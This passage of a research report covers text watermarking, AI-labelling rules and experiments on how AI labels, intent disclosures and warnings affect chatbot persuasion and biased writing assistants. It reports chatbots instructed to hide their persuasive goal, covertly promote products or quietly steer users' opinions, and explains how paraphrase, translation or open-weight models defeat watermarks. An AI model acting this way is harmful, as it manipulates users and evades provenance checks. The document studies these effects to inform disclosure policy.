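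1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division changes with each new previous token.
2. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model picks its next token as usual, but now picks green ones more often.

A reader notices nothing, because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model. Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $G$ the number of green ones and $\gamma$ the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. A person who has never seen the lists will choose green tokens about $\gamma T$ times, and the test measures how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

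$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If $\gamma = 0.5$ and 70% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green, the detector finds 140 green tokens in a 200-token text where it expected 100. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so $z \approx 5.7$. In a 25-token text, it finds 17.5 on average where it expected 12.5, the standard deviation is 2.5, and $z = 2$. The shorter text has a lower $z$, even though the bias is equally strong, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

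The table extends the calculation to common changes made to text. The last column gives the chance, assuming a normal distribution, that a text without a watermark scores at least as high. These figures are calculated as if tokens were independent coin flips, which is not quite right for repetitive text.

| What the detector receives | Green tokens | $z$ | Chance without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
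| 200 tokens, unchanged | 140 of 200 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |
| 25 tokens, unchanged | 17.5 of 25 | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| 200 tokens, reworded so that half the neighbouring pairs survive | 120 of 200 | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| The 200 tokens inside a human-written article of 1,000 | 540 of 1,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 175 |
| 200 tokens, translated | 100 of 200 | 0 | 1 in 2 |

A detector that flagged every text scoring 2 or more would wrongly flag the work of about 23,000 writers in a million. Raising the threshold to 4 would reduce this to about 30. The detector would still catch about 96% of unchanged 200-token texts, but less than 1% of unchanged 25-token texts.

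As the fourth row shows, a watermark weakens when marked text is combined with other text, unlike the labels in Denning's model. An article that includes an AI-written paragraph has only a faint watermark, which gets fainter as the amount of human text increases. A detector can test the article in sections, but each additional section adds another chance of a false alarm.

Some text is hard to watermark even when it is long. If only one continuation makes sense, as in a quotation, a date or an official title, the watermark's bonus rarely changes which word the model picks. Fact-heavy arguments persuaded best in the experiments, and their names and figures leave less room for a watermark than the prose around them.

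The green list is now mainly the textbook version. In 2024, Google put a different design, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot. It draws several candidate tokens from the model and chooses between them in a knockout tournament, with secret scores deciding each match, instead of adding a bonus as the green list does. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Sumanth Dathathri, Abigail See and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared user feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. OpenAI wrote in the same year that it had built a text watermark but had not released it, partly because the mark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. OpenAI has since committed to watermarking by signing the Code, as have Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

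### Where the watermark gives out

The Code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens because current methods can't mark them with even basic reliability. This exemption covers a great deal of persuasion. The AI that tied with the coached debaters wrote about 50 words per message, or roughly 70 tokens, so a provider could leave all of its messages unmarked. If the provider did mark them, a detector would need several messages from the same conversation to reach a firm result.

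Rewording weakens a watermark but seldom removes it entirely. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect watermarks in text that people had thoroughly paraphrased. They needed 800 tokens on average, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Translation does more damage because the watermark is a pattern in the particular tokens, and translation replaces them. OpenAI found its own unreleased method vulnerable to translation and to rewriting by another model. People translate and rewrite text for innocent reasons, so a missing watermark is not a sign of bad faith.

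Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. The green-list bonus isn't part of the model's weights. The software that picks the tokens applies it, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave that step out. The Code encourages model developers to build watermarking in, but it lets developers of open-source models meet the ban on removing metadata with a note about good practice in the documentation. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, said the second draft needed strengthening on open-weight models, privacy, the integrity of the provenance chain and public reporting. A campaign with some technical skill can avoid the watermark that will be in all the text ordinary users generate with commercial chatbots.

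Even when a mark survives, readers may have no way to check for it. Signatories must provide a free detector, but Bontcheva and colleagues let them limit access to the detector for free-form text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until the technology improves, because unreliable results could mislead the public. This concern is fair, since a teacher who relies on a weak detector can do a lot of harm to an innocent student. But the limit also means that the readers the mark is supposed to inform depend on someone else to check for it.

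The experts must also upload content to every provider's detector in turn, a problem IPTC describes for images. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors, for instance through a shared service or a public signpost in the content that points to the right detector. This will save time, but running many detectors on one text also raises the chance of a false alarm. If fifty detectors each wrongly flag one human text in a thousand, and their errors are independent, about 5% of human texts will be flagged by at least one.

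The Code calls for "low error rates" on texts of different lengths and kinds, but sets no maximum. It also calls for tests against paraphrasing, repeated translation, inserted characters and look-alike letters. There were no recognised benchmarks when Bontcheva and her co-drafters published it in June 2026, so each provider tests against its own and shows the documentation to regulators on request. Google used 20 million responses to measure whether the watermark made Gemini's answers worse, not how often the detector is right about a paragraph that several people have edited. Outsiders need that accuracy figure to judge how far to trust a positive result, but the Code doesn't oblige any provider to publish it.

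### California, China and political advertising

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed its start to August 2026. The act requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detector. It does not cover text, such as an AI-written letter to voters.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require providers to add visible labels to AI-generated text in many services and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must also check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated, a step the EU leaves voluntary. This restores some of the labelling lost when content moves between services, though a platform can't find metadata that someone removed by copying the text.

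All these laws concern identity disclosure. The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising comes closer to intent disclosure. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), it requires an advertisement to be recognisable as political and to name its sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to target the advertisement, the recipient must also learn the main criteria and why they were chosen. The sponsor's name often reveals the goal, and the targeting notice covers part of what the advertiser knew about the recipient, but the advertiser doesn't have to reveal how many versions it tested. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in 2025, and both blamed the regulation.

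Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose the advertising rules as a model for persuasive chatbots, which the regulation doesn't cover. They report an experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's intent and instructions roughly halved its effect, while an AI label alone made no meaningful difference. Currently, a campaign that pays for an advertisement for a pension policy must name itself and explain whom it targeted. If the campaign uses a chatbot to argue for the same policy with each visitor to its website, Article 50 requires a notice that the visitor is talking to an AI and a watermark that the visitor may not be able to check.

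## Experiments on whether readers discount an argument they know comes from an AI

Labeling a chatbot as an AI protects visitors only if the label makes them believe the chatbot's arguments less. Perl stops a program that is about to pass tainted data to a shell, whatever the programmer thinks of the data, but nothing similar stops a reader from accepting a labeled argument. Since 2024, several research teams have measured whether labels reduce belief.

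### One message under three labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies. The messages argued that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that drug imports endanger safety controls, that college athletes should get salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four, at about 100 words each, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They chose issues on which few people have firm views, so that the messages had a chance of changing readers' minds.

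One group read that an expert AI model trained in US policy had written the text, another read that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author. On average, participants moved 9.74 points towards the message's position on a 100-point scale. In a preprint with the same title, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) reported shifts of 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. These differences were not significant, and the labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

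Most participants believed the labels. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, and 89.3% of the human-label group wrongly believed that a human expert had. Among those who saw no label, 39% guessed a human, 31% guessed an AI, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore informed people about the message's origin, but the message persuaded them just as much.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect, because its 95% confidence interval includes a 1.7-point reduction from the AI label, just under a fifth of the shift. Older people responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one. "Expert AI model" is also a flattering description, and a plainer label might have a larger effect. In a British experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people judged labelled content less accurate, but the broader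 effects were limited.

Readers may have been reasonable to ignore the label. The message about athletes cites $18.9 billion in college sports revenue for 2019, and the accuracy of that figure doesn't depend on who wrote the message. Even when the facts are accurate, a reader would want to know what the author left out, which depends more on the author's purpose than on whether the author is human.

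### A chatbot with its instructions on display

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two kinds of disclosure in July 2026, a week before Article 50 took effect. They chose 60 policy issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found people relatively easy to persuade, and had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They gave the chatbot the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the earlier experiments, including an order not to reveal its goal. Participants knew that the chat was outreach from a campaign.

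The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's AI label and a sentence explaining that their conversation partner was a chatbot. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this aim. This card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions word for word. The server running the chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

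| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Identified their partner as an AI afterwards | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Disagreed explicitly during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI label made no detectable difference. To show that its effect really was small, rather than that they had failed to find it, the researchers used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided that they would treat any difference under 3.7 points as negligible. They then tested whether the true difference could be as low as −3.7 or as high as +3.7. If $\hat d$ is the estimated difference and $SE$ its standard error, the test rules out both when

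$$\hat d - 1.645\,SE > -3.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d + 1.645\,SE < 3.7$$

After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the estimate was 0.06 with a standard error of 1.23, which gives a range from about −2.0 to 2.1. The label therefore removed at most about a sixth of the persuasive effect.

The simplest explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the control group recognised the chatbot as an AI without a label, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their result may not apply to a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who wrote a post. But participants in the study by Gallegos and colleagues were in roughly that position. Many of them learned something from the label, and it still had no significant effect on persuasion.

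Disclosing the intent lowered the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, and the estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues. Of the people who saw the longer card, 79% could recall what it disclosed. If the card affected only those people, it lowered their shift by about 8.6 points, or roughly two-thirds. Inattention therefore explains some, but not all, of the persuasion that remained.

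### Knowing that the speaker wants something

Psychologists use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about attempts to influence them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described it in 1994 in a study of how consumers cope with advertising and selling. Someone who recognises a persuasion attempt stops treating the message simply as information and asks what the speaker wants and which tactics they are using. For example, a shopper takes a friend's praise of a phone as evidence that the phone is good, but a sales assistant on commission could just as well be praising it to make the sale.

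On this account, an identity disclosure fails because knowing that a speaker is an AI doesn't tell listeners whether the message is meant to persuade them. An intent disclosure tells them that it is, but should add little where the intent is already obvious, as in a television advertisement.

The other answers in the 2026 experiment fit this account. People who had seen the intent card were 0.7 points more aware, on a seven-point scale, that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They also reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they had not simply stopped listening. But the researchers asked these questions after measuring the change in opinion, so they can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift.

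In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a general warning before they discussed politics with a chatbot. The warning explained that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learnt the specific view their chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference.

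This complicates the case for protecting readers by tracking where arguments come from, because a website could show everybody the same general warning without any provenance record. With only about 400 people in each group, the second experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from naming the goal. Even so, a reminder that chatbots may have motives seems to produce much of the effect that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got from displaying the actual instructions.

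Any advantage of tracking over a general warning would have to come from the items left unlabelled. A label separates some items from others, whereas a general warning applies equally to a campaign's chatbot and to one trying to give a balanced answer. Both of Orchinik and Rand's chatbots were trying to persuade, so the experiment didn't test how the warning would affect people's response to a balanced one. Overall trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which is encouraging, but people could trust AI in general as much as before and still be less willing to accept a sound argument from it.

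### Warnings that people believe and then disregard

Even an explicit warning can fail to reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people described a dispute from their own lives to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Another added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

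Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The researchers had decided beforehand that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.15 standard deviations. The confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend slightly beyond that, so a small protective effect remains possible.

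Flattery may be harder to resist than a political argument because it gives people nothing to argue against. The persuasion-knowledge account depends on listeners looking for flaws, and few people look for flaws in the view that they behaved well. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and validated as before, and that feeling may be what changes their judgement. The wording of the warnings could matter too, because saying that a chatbot "may" agree with its users sounds less worrying than saying that it has been instructed to.

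A second case comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When they listed sponsored books near the top of ordinary search results, 22% of people chose one. When they instructed a chatbot to promote those books, 61% did. The researchers warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked each of those books "Sponsored". This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to a taint label, because the mark was attached to the individual item and appeared before the decision. Still, 55.5% of this group chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly different from 61%.

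After the choice, the researchers explained the whole scheme and let people exchange their book for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and the labels as among those who had not. Apparently some people had read the warning without applying it to their own choice until the researchers explained it again. However, the sponsored books were chosen at random and were therefore no worse than the others, so people lost little by following the recommendation.

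A test of a taint label has to measure the belief or decision the label is meant to protect. The sycophancy warnings would have seemed successful if the only measure had been people's opinions of the chatbot. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) found a similar gap between opinions and attitude change with a chatbot that secretly adapted to its users' bodily signals. After the researchers revealed this, people rated its messages as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. The researchers always told people halfway through the session, so tiredness could also explain the lower ratings.

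### Discounting arguments that were right

When a warning does work, it can also keep people from accepting a correction. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that its training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

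The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Without any warning, 34% of people gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22% of those who saw this one. In the transcripts, people who had seen the warning wrote more and argued more, much like those who saw the intent card in the British experiment, but here they were arguing against the expert consensus.

A plain AI label can also make a correction less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 to debate it with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 among people who thought their partner was human. The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups. The researchers had expected people to be more open to a machine because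 it doesn't judge them. Participants considered the supposed human more neutral, which may explain much of the difference.

The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the human-label group may have been more trusting than the other group. An earlier experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues, on conspiracy theories in general, used nearly the same method and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people rely more on the source when their own health is at stake, or because people have become more wary of chatbots. If they are right, telling people they are talking to an AI matters when it would otherwise pass for a person, because it removes the extra trust that people give to a human.

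None of these labels helped people discount bad arguments more than good ones. Taint marks don't separate good data from bad either, but in a computer a later check can release the good data. The participants had to do that checking themselves during a few minutes of conversation, and many seem to have discounted everything the chatbot wrote.

### What labels do to content without one

Origin should count for more with photographs, because a camera image is evidence that something happened and an AI-generated image is not. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels reduced willingness to share the posts by somewhat less.

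To test labels on AI-generated images, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of the claims in each set were true. A control group saw no labels, another group saw correct labels on all AI images, and the last group saw a third of the images labelled wrongly.

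Labels helped slightly with the posts they were designed for, which paired false claims with AI images. People rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But labelling also led them to believe fewer true claims with labelled AI images and more false claims with real photographs. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

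To measure the overall result, the researchers used a score called sensitivity, which is independent of a person's general readiness to believe things. If $H$ is the share of true claims that someone accepts and $F$ the share of false claims that they accept, it is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who only guesses scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, this corresponds to being right about 59% and 58% of the time. The decline was tiny and only just significant, but the labels certainly did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones.

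People were suspicious of the labels but relied on them, even when many were wrong. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% thought some AI images were unlabeled. Three-quarters of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

Researchers had already found this pattern with fact-checking and called it the implied truth effect. Once some false stories carry a warning, readers assume the rest have passed a check. The effect may be weaker for written arguments. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that put AI labels on headlines and found no effect on unlabelled ones.

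Perl can safely treat unmarked data as clean because it marks everything that comes in from outside. No labelling scheme for AI text is nearly as complete. European law, for instance, lets publishers leave the visible label off an article that an editor has approved, so a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the text. An intent label could create a worse version of this problem if honest campaigns used it and dishonest ones didn't. Readers would then discount the honest campaigns and might trust the dishonest ones more than before, although no experiment has yet tested this.

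### From an experimenter's card to a campaign's

The intent card that halved persuasion combined several disclosures, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate their effects. The most damning disclosure may have been that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim. A campaign that didn't give its chatbot such orders could publish a much milder card, and people might resist its arguments less. The researchers also expect the effect to weaken as people get used to such disclosures, and each participant saw the card for only one conversation. It's also unclear whether people would still remember the card when the argument came back to mind weeks later.

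Even under these favourable conditions, about half of the effect remained when the label was present. A campaign that disclosed its intent would need to talk with roughly 200,000 people to change opinion as much in total as one that disclosed nothing and talked with 100,000.

Disclosure might protect people better by making them leave before the chat starts. Only 15 of the 1,025 participants who reached a disclosure card quit at that point, but the participants came from a panel that pays people to finish surveys. A visitor to a campaign's website could close the window as soon as the card appeared without losing any payment.

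Outside such experiments, people may also have few persuasive conversations to leave. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive chat moved another group by 0.36. The hidden chatbot rarely had a chance to argue, and 40% of the people in its group never saw basic income mentioned. On this evidence, intent labels are most useful on chatbots designed to persuade, where a card at the start of the conversation is also easiest to provide. But the study covered only one issue, and a company with hundreds of millions of users might consider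 even a very small shift worthwhile.

The card's truthfulness is the hardest part to reproduce outside an experiment. The researchers took the chatbot's instructions from the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and quoted them accurately. A campaign would write its own card, and "This assistant provides information about pension reform" might be accurate without putting anybody on guard. Even quoting the instructions would not always help. If a reward model chose each reply, as in some of those experiments, the instructions could be neutral and the replies still persuasive because of how they were selected.

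Readers could not easily spot a misleading card from the chatbot's behaviour. Salvi and colleagues told one version of their shopping chatbot to conceal its promotion. It sold fewer sponsored books than the version that promoted them freely, but 41% of people still chose one. When asked afterwards which products the chatbot had favoured, people averaged under 10% accuracy. Someone other than the reader would have to inspect the instructions, the selection method and the logs, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit.

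Campaigns also have a reason to resist such a rule. Participants who saw the intent card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label produced no such reaction. A campaign that had to choose between the two disclosures would therefore prefer the AI label, which doesn't reduce its persuasive effect or public approval.

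## Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

In those experiments, researchers could attach each label to a message, a chat window or a book in a catalogue. A writing assistant that influences its user may leave nothing to label. The user writes and signs the text and then holds the opinion, so software that looks for AI-written arguments finds a human author.

### A hidden instruction behind the suggestions

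Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to use a mock-up of Reddit to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for a second or two. They could accept a suggestion word by word with the tab key. The software added a hidden instruction to each request it sent to the model. For half of the assisted writers, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

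People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this effect, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Even among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, the opinions they expressed differed clearly between groups.

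The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two assistants moved opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. When the suggestions matched a user's own view, only 10% of users recognised that the suggestions were one-sided. When the suggestions opposed their view, 30% did, and more than half still called them balanced and reasonable.

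### Warnings before and after

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the 1,485 people in the first wrote about standardized testing in education. Some got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before they began, and some had no help. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured, on a five-point scale, than the unaided group. Reading the list had a weaker effect. The autocomplete effect would be roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, which argued openly.

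About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Comparing them with the unaided group is slightly risky, because people who refuse suggestions may differ from people who never got any. In the 2023 experiment, however, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing started out further from the AI's position, and the comparison understates how far they moved.

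The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. People who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group's views stayed the same. Roughly three-quarters of assisted writers found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

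Some participants learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

This is surprising, because warnings usually help people resist an ordinary persuasive message. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes an earlier review of 12 studies in which warned people were less persuaded, with an average correlation of 0.18 (a difference of roughly 0.37 standard deviations).

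Williams-Ceci's explanations for the shift suggest why autocomplete might be different. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or think of the AI's side more readily. In the first two cases, people change their minds because of their own essay, which a warning about the AI gives them no reason to distrust. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations and measured only short-term effects. Nobody has yet tested a warning that appears beside each suggestion.

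### Influence without copied words

The writers who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions and still changed their minds are a human counterpart to Fenton's program, which Denning used as an example of implicit flow. Software that tracks text could not have traced the influence, because no text passed from the assistant to the essay.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and by analysing the logs of 1,291 more sessions. The interviewees described being interrupted before they had worked out what they thought about social media. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen, instead of what they wanted to say. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because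 they "weren't wrong". People reworded the suggestions they accepted and added examples from their own lives. They felt in control throughout because they could always delete a suggestion, although they couldn't choose which suggestions they saw.

Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. Two interviewees disliked what the assistant proposed and wrote a rebuttal, so its suggestion still determined their topic. This is similar to the skipped assignment in Fenton's program.

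In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared somewhere in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. For text that people had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Neither figure measures only the assistant's influence, because someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence of that influence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected, though these totals include suggested text that they accepted.

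A watermark would have caught little of this. The median participant accepted 28 suggested words in a 112-word essay. Suppose the assistant had used a green-list watermark strong enough to make 70% of its tokens green. In an essay of about 150 tokens, a detector would count around 82 green tokens, compared with 75 expected in unmarked text. That is 1.2 standard deviations above the expected count, and about one unmarked text in nine would score at least that high.

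Denning's remedy is to label whatever the marked data could have influenced. This would mark every sentence on the topic from the first suggestion onwards, including rebuttals, as well as the writer's final opinion.

### What people remember about where an idea came from

In principle, people could do the labeling themselves by remembering which ideas came from the machine. Psychologists call this source monitoring. On the leading account, memories have no tag that gives their origin, so people infer it from whatever else they recall, such as where they were, what the words looked like or how hard they had to think. They guess when those clues are weak.

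In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this with 184 people. Participants proposed short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, they saw the sentences again and said where the idea behind each one had come from.

| Correct about the source of the idea | Wrote the sentence alone | Wrote the sentence with AI |
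|---|---|---|
| Own idea | 92% | 64% |
| Idea from the AI | 38% | 79% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they were wrong about where it came from more often than they were right. Their confidence averaged about 80%, and it was barely lower when they were wrong.

In the table, people who had written the sentence alone claimed the idea as theirs 92% of the time when it was theirs and 62% of the time when it was the AI's. With an AI-assisted sentence, the figures were 64% and 21%. The sensitivity score $d'$ that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used is 1.1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so people could distinguish the ideas about equally well in both, but those who had written the sentence alone were more inclined to claim an idea as theirs. They seem to have recognised their own wording and assumed that the idea was theirs as well. The ideas were brainstormed keywords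 rather than political opinions, but conscientious users of writing assistants also edit drafts into their own words.

### When a discounted message recovers

Even if a label leads the reader to discount an argument, the reader may later remember the argument and forget the reason for discounting it. Researchers first noticed this during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film had a larger effect on American soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. They called this the sleeper effect.

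Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets, most of them from American university students. Each involved a message with a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source or a note that its conclusion was false. On average, agreement with these messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first test and a later one. Agreement rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message, so the distrusted messages did not really become more persuasive on average. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The gap between credible and distrusted sources therefore narrows over time, mainly because messages from credible sources become less persuasive.

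A true recovery, of about 0.25 standard deviations, appeared under narrower conditions. The argument had to be strong, and the reason for distrust had to be strong enough to cancel most of its effect at first. Readers had to be able and motivated to think about the message, and to learn the reason for distrust after reading it. There was no sleeper effect when they learned the reason first.

This supports the EU's rule that disclosure must come no later than first exposure. It also gives some reason to expect the effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent card to last, since people saw the card before the chat, but nobody has tested this. The risk is greater when a reader accepts an article and only later learns who was behind it. The sleeper effect hardly matters for biased autocomplete, because the warnings never reduced its influence.

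### Four steps from a suggestion to a stranger's screen

Suppose a company that sells standardized tests offers a free writing assistant and instructs it to favour testing. Ruth, a parent, uses it to write to her school board. It suggests a sentence saying that nobody can compare grades from different schools without a common test. Ruth deletes the sentence and writes that her daughter got an A for work that would have earned a C at her cousin's school. Later she tells her friend Tom that grades mean nothing across schools. Tom, who has never used the assistant, posts on the town's forum that a parent he knows has seen how unfair grading is without a common test.

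| Step | Label in a strict system | What remains in practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft | Untrusted and written to favour testing, with the company's instructions attached | The provider's logs, if it keeps them |
| Ruth's edit | The same label on her letter, including the story about her daughter | Ruth's name, and an editing history if her software saves one |
| Conversation | The same label on what she says about testing, and on Tom's opinion of it | Tom's memory that Ruth told him |
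| Tom's post | The same label on the post and on every reader it influences | Tom's username and "a parent I know" |

The second step is the last at which software could help. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, an editor that keeps a history of the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Such an editor could also record suggestions that the writer ignored. Ruth did check whether the suggestion was right, in a way, by comparing it with her own experience, and her story is true. But she had no way to check which arguments against testing the assistant had left out, so a strict system would not accept her check as endorsement.

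Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write a paragraph on a political issue and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's version only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Nobody had told the models to persuade, but the AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme and more confident to readers than the ones they wrote themselves. Telling writers that AI tends to have this effect didn't make them edit more. The AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the ones people wrote themselves.

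AI influence is even harder to track in speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) traces words that ChatGPT favours into academic talks on YouTube and a collection of 1.4 million podcast episodes. Such patterns can show that a population has picked up vocabulary from a machine, but not that Ruth got her view of grading from one.

By the fourth step, a detector that reports no AI-written text is right. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises a similar problem with fake-news warnings, since a friend may pass on an article without its warning tag. A platform could at least recognise that article and restore the tag, but Tom's post matches nothing that anyone has labelled.

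### Marking everyone or marking no one

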